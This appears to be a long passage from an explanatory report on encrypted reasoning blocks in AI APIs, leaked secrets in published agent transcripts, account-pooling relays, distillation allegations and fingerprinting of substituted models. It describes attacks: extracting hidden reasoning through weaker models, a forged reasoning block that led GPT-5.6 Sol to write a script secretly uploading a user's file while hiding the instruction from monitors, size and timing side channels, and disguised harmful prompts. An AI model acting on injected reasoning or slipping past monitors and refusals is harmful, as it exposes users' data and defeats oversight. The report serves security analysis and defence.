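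The researchers also used recovered traces to look for signs that earlier models had learned from Claude. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model, the first 1% of a Claude Opus 4.8 trace and let it continue. On 29 of 30 problems, its visible answer shared more words and phrases with Claude's answer than it did without that opening. Inkling, another open model, showed no comparable change. This may suggest that Kimi K3 had trained on Claude's output, but the researchers caution that the result cannot establish this. Kimi K3 could have picked up the style from Claude text on the public internet, for example. The experiment also gave no evidence that anyone had exploited the encrypted blocks.

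### Private data in public transcripts

Many developers publish transcripts of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using tools) so that others can study or reproduce the work. These transcripts often include the encrypted blocks. Because the blocks worked across accounts, a stranger could get them decoded using their own account.

Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where people share code and data, and decoded 315,320 blocks. A language model then searched the results for private information:

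| | Total | With a privacy leak | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 315,320 | 1,028 | 0.3% |
| Sessions | 6,708 | 328 | 4.9% |

The share of sessions is much higher because a session contained 47 blocks on average, and one bad block is enough to expose it. The researchers found 367 pieces of personal data and 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, which are secret keys that give access to online services. These totals include benchmark sessions, in which testers give the model an invented person's details, so some of the personal data did not belong to real people. But sessions from real users alone contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses.

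Some of these leaks happened after a user asked an agent to remove secrets from a project before publishing it. The model went back through the conversation and listed the secrets in its hidden reasoning, so the user could remove them from all the visible text and still publish the passwords in an encrypted block.

A broader count, which included a third category of private information, came to 704 items in genuine users' sessions, 640 of which also appeared in the visible conversation. These matches are better evidence of accurate recovery than the token counts, because a model that received only the encrypted block could hardly have guessed somebody's password.

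The other 64 items appeared nowhere in the visible text. The researchers suggest that the user had deleted them from the text or that the agent had retrieved them from a memory of earlier sessions. These cases are the most worrying for users and the hardest to verify, since the small model could have made some of them up.

The 4.9% figure applies only to this collection, which was not a random sample of agent sessions. The researchers expect private transcripts to contain more secrets, because agents running on people's own machines or inside working services are more likely to handle sensitive information.

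### Other uses of a portable block

The researchers also gave one example of a trace with harmful details that the answer left out. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to think about why some cars are easy to steal and then to answer only with advice for manufacturers. The answer was harmless, but the recovered trace described the cars' weaknesses and how thieves exploit them. One mild example doesn't show how often this happens or how dangerous the material can be.

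Someone can also misuse an encrypted reasoning block without reading it. The researchers produced a block in which a model decided to follow a malicious instruction, then placed it in an unrelated conversation, where the model treated it as its own earlier reasoning. When asked for a script to edit a presentation, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server. A person who resumed a shared session containing such a block would have seen nothing suspicious in the conversation.

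In this case, the encryption helped the attacker. It hid the instruction from the victim and from any monitoring software that reads only visible text, while the valid authentication tag caused the server to treat the block as genuine.

### Binding a block to its conversation

The simplest repair that Panfilov and colleagues propose is to put the customer's account number into the associated data. When a block comes back, the server compares that number with the account making the request and rejects the block if they differ. This check doesn't require the server to store anything, and it would have stopped strangers from decoding published transcripts.

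To tie a block to its session as well, the server would add a value that depends on the previous block. In slightly simplified notation:

a(n+1) = H(user ‖ session ‖ H(r(n) ‖ s2) ‖ s1)

Here r(n) is the reasoning in block n, and a(n+1) is the value that the server puts in the next block's associated data. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the text changes. The symbol ‖ joins pieces of text, and s1 and s2 are salts, extra values that the server mixes in.

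Suppose the retailer's conversation about the late parcel has produced three blocks. If a stranger submits the third block, the check fails because the account is wrong. If the retailer submits it in a new session, the check fails because the session is wrong. If the retailer keeps the session but removes the second block, the third no longer matches the block before it. But if the retailer submits all three blocks in order and adds a new question, the check passes, because the request looks exactly like an ordinary next message.

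The researchers acknowledge that, even with binding, someone who resends a whole conversation in order can still ask a compatible model to copy out the reasoning. Binding would make this harder, because an attacker would need the full session rather than a single block.

They also recommend that a server never accept the same block twice. Taken literally, this would break normal use, because the customer's software sends the earlier blocks back with each new message. A server could make exceptions for genuine continuations, but it would have to record the blocks it had seen, and developers adopted encrypted blocks partly to avoid storing such records.

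The shared key also creates a risk because an outsider may be able to learn something about two messages if a server encrypts both with the same key and nonce. Green thought that Anthropic's 12-byte nonces were probably a bit short for this reason. If the server picks nonces at random, the chance of a repeat among a trillion blocks under one key is roughly six in a million. The danger is greater if the nonces are predictable, so the proposed repair includes a fresh, unpredictable nonce for every block.

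A developer could avoid most of this by keeping the reasoning on its own servers and giving the customer only a random reference number. That would need far more storage, and the server would still have to check that the reference belonged to the account using it. Or the developer could delete the reasoning after each answer, as some open models allow, but the model would then have to redo that reasoning in the next turn.

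### Shortened histories and changes of model

Strict binding causes trouble for honest customers because they often edit conversations. A session may grow too long for the model to read at once, so the customer's software replaces the oldest messages with a summary. If each block depends on everything before it, this change invalidates all the remaining blocks.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree. The server hashes every block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. If it keeps that value, it can later confirm that a surviving block belonged to the original conversation without access to the deleted ones. The surviving blocks would have to stay in their original order, but earlier blocks could be missing.

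Switching models is harder to accommodate. Customers often start a task with an expensive model and finish it with a cheaper one. The researchers' design lets a session branch when the customer switches, so the cheaper model inherits the earlier reasoning. But this preserves the arrangement that caused the leak. Account and session checks would stop a stranger, but a customer who wanted to copy a strong model's reasoning could still switch to a weaker model in the same session.

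To stop that customer, the server has to restrict which models can read a block. The researchers propose that the server reject any block that a different model version produced. Customers would then lose the earlier reasoning whenever they, or a router acting for them, switched models.

As a compromise, Anthropic lets several of its most capable models read reasoning blocks from less capable ones, but not the reverse. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 can read blocks from Claude Opus 5.5, but no other model can read theirs. A conversation therefore keeps its reasoning when it switches from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, but loses it when it switches back.

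More models can read the reasoning blocks of older models than those of newer ones. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, can read the blocks of Claude Opus 4.8, so keeping that reasoning secret depends partly on how well Haiku 5.5 refuses to repeat it.

### How Anthropic's conversation check works

Anthropic also ties each block to the text that came before it, which it calls "preserved thinking". When a customer sends a block back, the server checks that the customer has not changed the general instructions, the list of tools or any earlier message. Each block also records the one before it, so removing a block from the middle of a conversation invalidates all the later ones. Customers can still remove blocks from the start. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that without these checks, customers could edit the conversation before a block and get Claude to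 print its reasoning.

This is stricter than the researchers' chain, which covers the order of the blocks but not the wording of the messages. If a customer's software summarises the first 80 messages of a conversation and keeps the last 20 word for word, the blocks in those 20 fail the check because Claude produced them when it had the full history. The customer can remove those blocks, start again from the summary alone, or let Anthropic's server shorten the conversation. The server's edits don't count as changes because it compares the conversation as the customer sent it.

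By default, a failed check produces an error. Customers can choose to drop the invalid blocks instead, and Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can use many more tokens.

The protection varies with the model and the age of the account:

| Model | Accounts subject to the conversation check | Blocks work only in the original or a linked account |
|---|---|---|
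| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | All | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 | Those created since 31 August 2026 | No |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation abuse there. This also gave existing customers time to change their software. The rules cover accounts on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as well as Anthropic's own platform. Accounts within one organisation are linked automatically, so a company can move a task between its departments. But a service that spreads one customer's conversation over unrelated accounts will lose the reasoning each time it switches accounts.

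The conversation check can't be what first stopped the attack, because Panfilov and colleagues could no longer reproduce their results in August. The check arrived with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026). Anthropic mentions other measures against distillation, including improved classifiers and limits on moving reasoning from advanced models to weaker ones, and either of these could explain the change. Failing to reproduce one attack doesn't show which defence worked or whether a different approach would get past it.

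### Retiring old keys

Binding new blocks to an account or session doesn't protect the blocks in published transcripts, which contain no account or session to check. Panfilov and colleagues recommend that developers replace every key used before the repair and refuse any block made with a retired key. People who had collected old blocks could then no longer get them decoded. This wouldn't protect secrets that somebody had already read, so a user whose password may be in a published block would still need to change it.

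Retiring a key also cuts off legitimate customers, such as a company that paused a long research task in June. The researchers therefore suggest a fixed period in which servers accept both old and new blocks. During that time, customers could prove that they owned an old session and have its blocks reissued in the new format.

The longer that period lasts, the longer old blocks in public transcripts stay exposed, because a server that accepts old blocks without checking who owns them can still decode them. A developer could shorten the exposure by accepting old blocks only to reissue them to their verified owners, but this would interrupt more customers' work.

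### What a bound block still exposes

Even with perfect binding, a model has to read the reasoning to continue from it. A customer can return a block to the right model in the right conversation and ask about its contents in the next message. Anthropic's check allows this because adding a message at the end changes nothing before the block. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden".

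The remaining protection comes from the model's training and the filters around it. Some newer Claude models may refuse a request for their internal reasoning, and the API then gives attempted reasoning extraction as the reason. Repairing the blocks makes these defences more useful, because an attacker then has to get past a strong model's defences and can't choose a weaker model instead.

Binding also doesn't hide how much a model has reasoned. Green gave a model a secret it was not supposed to reveal and made the amount of reasoning depend on that secret. The size of the encrypted block then revealed the secret one bit at a time. Response times produced a similar signal, so even a user who never sees the blocks might be able to exploit the leak. Green didn't find any of the developers' secrets this way. To prevent such leaks, a model would have to decide whether to reason about a secret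 before doing so, and Green notes that this decision often takes reasoning too.

Encryption protects only the text in the reasoning field. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) examines reasoning that appears outside that field, though it compares models rather than serving paths.

Users still can't inspect their own blocks for private data. If an agent has handled passwords or personal information, the researchers advise removing every block before sharing the transcript.

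### Whether a reseller was involved

In controlled tests on the developers' own services, Panfilov and colleagues found that protection varied between models from the same developer. The tests don't show that a cloud platform or another reseller leaked anything.

Anthropic states that reasoning blocks made on its own API, Bedrock or Google Cloud's service still work on the other two, except blocks from the four models whose blocks are tied to an account.

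Anthropic intends this compatibility, and customers depend on it. For several hours on 23 January 2026, blocks from one platform caused errors on another. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) advised customers not to mix traffic between the three services until engineers fixed the fault.

A portable block is only as well hidden as the least protected server that will decrypt it. If one platform kept an older filter or a more compliant small model, a customer could in principle take reasoning produced on the developer's API and have it decoded on that platform. Panfilov and colleagues did not test this.

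## How do relays weaken limits on who may use a model?

Anthropic's fix for encrypted reasoning ties each block of reasoning to an account, so it works best when an account belongs to one person or company. A relay pools accounts and sends many people's requests through them. The developer can see the accounts but can't tell how many people use each one or who they are. The developer's filters still screen the text of every request that reaches its servers, but any rule that depends on who is asking becomes harder to enforce.

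Governments, developers and journalists often combine three claims: that relays give people access the developer has denied them, that relay operators can record every conversation, and that those records train competing models. Traffic measurements and open advertising strongly support the claim about access. The way a relay works lets its operator record every conversation, though outsiders know little about what operators keep. Nobody has publicly confirmed that relay records have trained a competing model.

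### Who runs the market

Chinese programmers call a relay a "transfer station". Qian (2026), a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated the relay market through public discussions, desk research and informal conversations, and published her findings in the newsletter ChinaTalk. She describes a supply chain in which most businesses handle only one or two steps. Suppliers obtain accounts in bulk. Relay operators pool the accounts, run the servers that forward requests, and collect payment. Their customers are programmers, companies, application developers, and smaller resellers who repackage access for individuals.

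Some accounts carry promotional credit, and others have spare capacity. Criminals also supply accounts paid for with stolen cards, but Qian couldn't establish what share of the accounts these make up.

This division of labour makes the market hard to shut down. If a developer closes a relay's accounts, the operator can buy more. If the operator gives up, its suppliers and customers can move to another relay. Qian estimates that a replacement can be running within hours.

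The sellers make little effort to hide. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who spend their days selling access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. Resellers advertise on GitHub, the messaging service Telegram and Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, and take payment in yuan. Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that 40 of the 100 services it surveyed also accepted cryptocurrency. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. Most relays do neither, and according to Qian the small ones usually go unpunished.

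In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. These checks show who opened an account, but not who uses it afterwards. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to pass such checks. Those people could face the consequences of what strangers do in their name.

### Why people use relays

Most customers seem to have ordinary reasons for using relays. Qian lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among the customers. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, Chinese academics and engineers said they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code.

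Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and since September 2025 it has refused to serve any organisation more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. A programmer at a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore therefore has no official way to use Claude at work.

Other developers set different limits. According to the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, Google permits the use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under rules that ban distillation, and OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. A Singapore firm that Anthropic bars might therefore be a legitimate Google customer.

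Relays also cost far less than official access. Qian found that they typically charge one yuan, about 14 US cents, for a dollar's worth of official usage. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) tracked 49 relays, and the cheapest had a median discount of 97.8%. One package offered $3,333 worth of Claude usage for 425 yuan, or roughly $60. At these prices, even someone who could open an official account has a reason to use a relay.

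Customers can save less than a relay advertises. The relay may substitute a cheaper model for the one it claims to offer. Relays that keep switching accounts also lose the benefit of caching, which lets a developer charge much less for text its servers have recently processed. Customers then pay full price for the same conversation history repeatedly.

### What a pool does to each control

In this invented example, a relay has 200 accounts and 1,000 customers, and it sends each request through any free account. The customers make 200,000 requests a day, so each account sends 1,000. One customer is planning a crime and makes 200 suspicious requests, which the relay happens to spread evenly, one through each account. The developer allows each account 100 requests an hour.

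| Control | If each person has one account | In this pool |
|---|---|---|
| Region ban | The developer sees the customer's payment details and network address | The developer sees the details of pooled accounts and the relay's address |
| Hourly limit | One person can send 100 requests | One person can send up to 20,000 while the others are idle |
| Suspension | The person loses access | The relay loses 0.5% of its accounts and the person carries on |
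| Abuse detection | All 1,000 requests in a busy customer's account come from one person, so 200 suspicious ones stand out | Each account contains one suspicious request among 1,000 |

Pooling makes records less useful even when one company holds them all. If a fraudster sends a hundred harmless-looking prompts through a relay connected only to Anthropic, Anthropic has every prompt, but they may be spread across a hundred accounts and mixed with other people's prompts.

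To find such a person, a developer has to search across accounts. Anthropic's system for this, Clio, looks for patterns across conversations. It found a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned the accounts. Spam is an easy case because the requests resemble each other. Qian points out that a plan split into different, individually innocent steps would be much harder to spot.

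The developer can also block a relay's network address, which cuts off all the relay's customers at once until the operator moves to a new address. Most of them will probably be programmers whose only violation was using the service from a country where it isn't allowed.

When a relay forwards requests to the genuine model, Anthropic's classifiers can still refuse a dangerous prompt, whoever wrote it. Qian therefore goes too far in arguing that the relay operator, rather than the developer, controls how the model runs for these customers. But Anthropic can't connect the refusal to a person, so someone who keeps trying doesn't build up a record that would get them banned. A filter that stops 99% of attempts offers much less protection against a customer who can make thousands of them.

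Relays could weaken limits on especially capable models in the same way. If a relay added an account with permission for advanced security work to its pool, all of the relay's customers might be able to use that permission. Qian worries that a terrorist could use the market's methods to get help with a biological weapon without leaving a trail, but she gives no example. Her investigation mainly concerns people who want generally available models at a lower price.

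### What Team Cymru measured

Team Cymru, a company that studies internet traffic, scanned the internet for relays. According to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of data, and the number later grew to more than 80,000. Of the first 10,867, 9,456 ran one open-source program and 1,353 ran its predecessor.

An internet scan contacts many network addresses and looks for replies typical of a particular program. It can show that a server is running relay software, but not how many customers the server has or whether its owner sells access. Qian reports that some Chinese programmers run their own relays so that they don't have to trust a stranger with their data, and a scan might not distinguish these private servers from a business with a thousand customers.

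The later figure also doesn't show that the market grew more than sevenfold. The researchers may have searched for longer, recognised more kinds of relay, or counted a relay twice if it changed address.

Much of this activity appears to be commercial, however. The main program's GitHub page lists 26 sponsors. Fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, and two sell accounts. The software can also bill individual users.

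The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. A developer would have to contact hundreds of companies to stop relays by complaining to hosts.

Traffic records provide stronger evidence that people in China use these servers. Team Cymru examined 304 relays hosted in the United States. More than 4,000 network addresses in China and Hong Kong, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, connected to them. These addresses uploaded about 14 terabytes and downloaded more than 7 over eight days in late August. The number of people could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, since a whole office can share one address and a phone can use several.

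Team Cymru also found 17 relays that sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. The relays uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. The researchers thought this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but they couldn't read the prompts or answers, so they couldn't confirm that anyone was distilling Claude.

An ordinary coding agent could easily produce the same ratio, because it sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose an agent starts fixing a bug by sending 200 kilobytes of code and instructions. The model returns 5 kilobytes at each step, which the agent adds to the conversation, so the first request is 200 kilobytes, the second is 205, and the fortieth is 395. Over 40 steps, the agent uploads 11,900 kilobytes and downloads 200, a ratio of about 60 to 1.

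Some kinds of distillation would produce a much lower ratio of input to output. A competitor that wanted worked solutions to mathematics problems would send short questions and receive long answers. But a competitor that wanted to copy Claude's skill as a coding agent would send the same long inputs as the programmer. The volume of data can't distinguish that competitor from the programmer, because they differ in what they do with the answers.

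### One relay at close range

In August 2026, Okta, a company that sells identity and login systems, published an investigation of individual services. One of them, Poison Claude, advertised four Claude models at 5–15% of the official price per token. According to its website, it pooled accounts and routed each request to one of them without showing the customer which.

A configuration mistake exposed Poison Claude's user figures, which listed 881 users, 872 of them as active. Okta couldn't verify these figures independently, and the service's definition of "active" is unknown, but an operator has little reason to inflate a number it didn't mean to publish. Okta believes the Chinese-language market for such services is much larger than the English-language one, so Poison Claude is probably not typical in size.

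Poison Claude attributed its low prices to free credit on Amazon Bedrock accounts, and Okta thinks the accounts probably came from fraudulent sign-ups. If requests did go through Bedrock, they would leave very little evidence of misuse, because AWS keeps no text for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models on offer. The relay operator might then have the only full record of a conversation. However, Okta describes the prompts as going to Anthropic and doesn't say which route each request took.

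The route was also unclear at a second service, which had almost 970 users according to The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026). A sample answer in its documentation contained a label typical of Google's cloud platform, but the answers in Okta's test did not. The operator may have switched suppliers since writing the documentation, or used several at once.

Okta reported Poison Claude to Cloudflare, which provided it with network services. Cloudflare put a phishing warning in front of the website but, as of 16 July, had declined to act against the address that handled customers' requests. People who had already signed up could presumably still use the service.

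### What operators can record

Like a router, a relay handles each request as readable text, so the operator can keep the prompt, the answer and any tool calls. The company behind a legitimate router, though, publishes a privacy policy that customers can hold it to. The latest version of the software that Team Cymru found on most relays includes a feature for auditing prompts.

Much less is known about what operators do with this ability. Neither Qian nor Okta describes obtaining a relay's stored conversations. An operator might save everything, keep only what it needs for billing, or delete the text immediately, and a customer can't tell which.

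Records of a coding agent's conversations can include a company's private source code, the engineers' decisions and the solution they accepted. Qian notes that these records would make good training material because they show both the work and which result a person judged correct. They could also help a fraudster or blackmailer.

Encrypted blocks of hidden reasoning pass through a relay with the rest of the conversation. Until developers fixed the weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found, a relay operator could in principle also have obtained some of that reasoning. There is no evidence that any operator did so.

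People who use a relay to stay anonymous to the developer show every prompt to the relay's operator. In June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned programmers about privacy breaches and illicit data trading involving relays, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* reports that the ministry's concerns included weak encryption, substituted models and the retention of customers' data. The ministry has political reasons to discourage the use of American AI, but Okta gives customers much the same warning.

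### The allegations of distillation

A competitor could use a relay to help train its own model, either by buying access and sending its own prompts or by buying recordings of other people's conversations from the relay's operator. The main public accusations concern competitors that sent their own prompts.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting Claude's abilities to improve their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said that commercial services that resell access to Claude carried the traffic, and that the accounts were spread across its own API and cloud platforms. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts.

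Anthropic can read the prompts and the account records, so it has far better evidence than someone measuring traffic from outside. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check how it linked the accounts to them. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations.

Qian disputes part of this account. She thinks Anthropic and the White House mistook a general market for something a few laboratories had built for themselves. A network of 20,000 accounts might be an ordinary relay with a laboratory among its many customers. In that case, the number of accounts is a poor measure of the size of the laboratory's campaign. The number of exchanges is a better measure if Anthropic separated the laboratory's requests from everyone else's.

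Fortune (2026) presented the case as part of a dispute over what is standard industry practice. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use on their own models. It objects that these companies broke its terms of service and regional limits to train rival models.

A White House memorandum made a similar accusation in April. It blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for deliberate "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to a policy report from the think tank CNAS (2026). The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. The embassy was responding to the White House, and its statement was not a reply from the companies Anthropic had named.

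On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Their joint advisory named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had accused. According to MeriTalk's summary, the six had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was likely aware of this.

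The advisory makes Anthropic's allegation more credible, because the agencies may have intelligence that companies lack. But the agencies may have relied on what the developers told them, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

The agencies also claimed, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A count of tokens can't establish this. A few billion tokens are a small share of the trillions used to train a large model, but a small amount of very good material can matter a great deal in the final stages of training. To measure how much Claude's answers contributed to a model, someone would have to compare it with a version trained without them.

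Another developer, OpenAI, suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation, according to the Atlantic Council. Together, the accusations make it fairly likely that some Chinese laboratories trained on American models' answers without permission. But the public evidence is mostly statements by parties with a stake in the matter, and the records behind those statements are not public.

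### Whether operators sell conversations to model developers

The evidence that operators sell their customers' conversations is much weaker. Chinese programmers told Qian that operators sell access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the recorded conversations. She writes that nobody has verified whether operators systematically collect and sell these records, or who buys them. Later in the article, she states that relay data "demonstrably" reaches buyers who use it for training, data trading or fraud, but her evidence doesn't support that stronger claim.

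She also found several public datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning on Hugging Face, with no clear source. They may have come from relay records, but anyone with an ordinary Claude account could also have collected the answers directly.

Low prices are another reason to suspect that operators sell users' conversations, but they don't show where the profit comes from. Qian thinks operators could hardly charge 5% or 10% of the official price unless they also sold the conversations. But Poison Claude charged about that much and attributed its prices to free credit. Operators can also save money by using stolen payment cards or substituting cheaper models.

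Chainalysis found that payments from cryptocurrency wallets with suspected links to China rise above normal in the days after an American developer releases a new model. The company, which sells tools for tracing such payments, suggests that buyers want the new abilities quickly, but acknowledges that it can't confirm the cause from its data. A laboratory that wanted to distil the model would pay soon after a release, but so would the engineers who told WIRED they were eager to try each new Claude.

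An investigator could in principle get direct evidence that a relay's records reach other developers by sending the relay invented facts that appear nowhere else and later asking competing models about them. If a model knew the facts, its developer had probably obtained the relay's records, unless the text had leaked somewhere else on the way. A negative result would not rule out a sale, because a buyer could have discarded that conversation or trained on it without the model remembering the details.

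## How can an outsider tell which model a reseller is serving?

A relay's customers can't see what happens to their conversations or which model answers them. This matters to anyone who tests safety through a reseller, because if the reseller has swapped the model, the tester may blame or credit the wrong developer.

Outsiders can't inspect the reseller's computers, so they have to infer the model from the API's responses. They can compare scores on benchmarks (standard sets of questions with known answers), look for a model's characteristic answers, compare the statistics of many answers, or examine metadata such as response times and token counts. Most of these tests need a trusted reference. For a proprietary model, this is usually the developer's API. For an open-weight model, it can be a copy the tester runs.

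### How a substitute distorts a safety test

When a reseller substitutes one model for another, a tester can mistake the substitute's output for a leak. Suppose a reseller advertises GPT-5, whose reasoning OpenAI hides, but runs an open model that prints its full reasoning before each answer. A tester who saw this text might report that the reseller had exposed GPT-5's hidden reasoning, when the text came from the open model.

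A substitute model can also hide a leak. Suppose a relay normally forwards requests to the genuine model through a cloud account that lacks the developer's newest filter. On the day of the test, that account has run out of credit, so the relay switches to a small open model. The small model refuses the tester's dangerous questions, and the tester records the path as safe. The next day the operator adds another account without the filter, and customers can get the restricted answers again.

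### Comparing benchmark scores

Zhang and colleagues searched the code published with research papers and found 17 shadow APIs, used in 187 papers. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Some published findings about named models may therefore describe other models.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers audited three popular shadow APIs, which they call A, E and H. They tested the same eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints, and sent the same questions to the developers' official APIs. The gap was largest for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. The official API answered 83.82% correctly, while the three shadow APIs averaged about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, the shadow APIs scored 40 to 43 percentage points below the official API.

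The researchers also sent harmful requests, disguised in several ways to get past the models' refusals, and had another model score how harmful each answer was. Scores through the shadow APIs were sometimes higher than through the official ones and sometimes lower. With one disguise, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through service A and 0.02 officially, a difference equivalent to about two more fully harmful answers per hundred requests. With another, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 0.67 through all three shadow APIs and 0.90 officially.

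The Gemini endpoints may have scored lower on harmfulness because they were worse at giving useful harmful answers, rather than because they were better protected. The same endpoints had failed most of the medical questions. Someone who tested Gemini only through these services would have underestimated the danger of the official model.

Benchmarks can miss a substitute that scores about as well as the advertised model on the chosen test. One endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, close to GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. Only a mathematics competition, AIME 2025, separated them clearly, with Qwen2.5-7B scoring 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

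Quantised copies, which are stored at lower precision, are even harder to detect this way. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.17% on a broad test of knowledge, and a quantised copy scored 77.84%. A low score can also have an innocent cause, such as a different temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words.

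### Fingerprinting

Fingerprinting means inferring which model produced a set of answers from patterns in those answers. The simplest method is to ask the model its name, but Cai and colleagues found that models usually gave only their family and developer, and that a seller could use a hidden instruction to make them claim another identity. Asking questions that different models tend to answer differently works better.

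Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, asked 94 models one-word questions such as "Name a smell" and counted the answers. Where most models say "lavender", one may say "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, and keep saying it. To identify an unknown endpoint, Parikh gives every known model a score for each answer received:

score = log[(n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V)]

Here n is the number of times the known model gave that answer in earlier samples, and N is the total number of samples for that question. V is the number of different answers the models gave between them, plus one. The model with the highest total over all questions is the best match. The 0.1 keeps one unfamiliar answer from ruling out a model.

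Suppose model A returned "petrichor" in six of eight samples, model B never did, and V is 20. The fraction inside the logarithm is 6.1/10 = 0.61 for A and 0.1/10 = 0.01 for B, so one "petrichor" answer favours A by 61 to 1. With 40 questions, the method identified the correct model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials.

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap, a program that converts a model's answers to a fixed set of questions into numbers and finds the known model whose numbers are the smallest distance away. They counted an endpoint as failing if the closest model wasn't the one advertised. They also noted endpoints where the advertised model was closest but the distance was more than 1.25 times that of the official API.

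| Sold as | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Match |
| GPT-5-mini | Match, large distance | Match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Match, large distance | Match | Match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Match | Match | Match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Match, large distance | Gemma 2 9B |
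| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Match | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed, and another three (12.50%) showed large distances.

To check the method, the researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three serving substitute models. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest endpoints in 3% of trials and missed substitutes in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so random error can't plausibly explain eleven flags. But commercial services may cause errors that the researchers' own endpoints didn't.

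### Why a match is not proof

The fingerprints are better evidence that an endpoint differed from the official one than of which model it served. Services A and E both sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on AIME 2025, where the similarly small Qwen2.5-7B got about 3% right, so GLM-4-9B probably didn't write their answers. LLMmap can only identify models in its library, and it labels any other model as the closest match. The sellers may also have mixed several models, or added instructions that changed the real GPT-5's style.

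In four of the eleven failures, the closest match was a larger or newer model related to the advertised one. Sellers have little reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who paid for GPT-5-mini, so LLMmap may have confused some closely related models. But service A charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have served the newer model at a profit.

A fingerprint also can't show what the seller intended. A reseller that buys from another intermediary may not know that the model was swapped, and software can switch models automatically when one is unavailable. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for any mismatch between the advertised model and the fingerprint, whether or not the operator meant to deceive.

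How much a flag proves also depends on how common substitution is. Suppose a tester with LLMmap's error rates checks 1,000 endpoints. If 400 serve a substitute model, the tester catches 380 of them and wrongly flags 18 honest endpoints, so about 95% of the flags are correct. If only 40 serve a substitute, the tester catches 38 and wrongly flags about 29, so only about 57% are correct.

Passing a fingerprint check doesn't prove that a reseller is serving the model faithfully. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the closest match on all three services, including the endpoints that failed most of the medical questions. The researchers suggest, but couldn't confirm, that the sellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money.

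### Comparing whole distributions of answers

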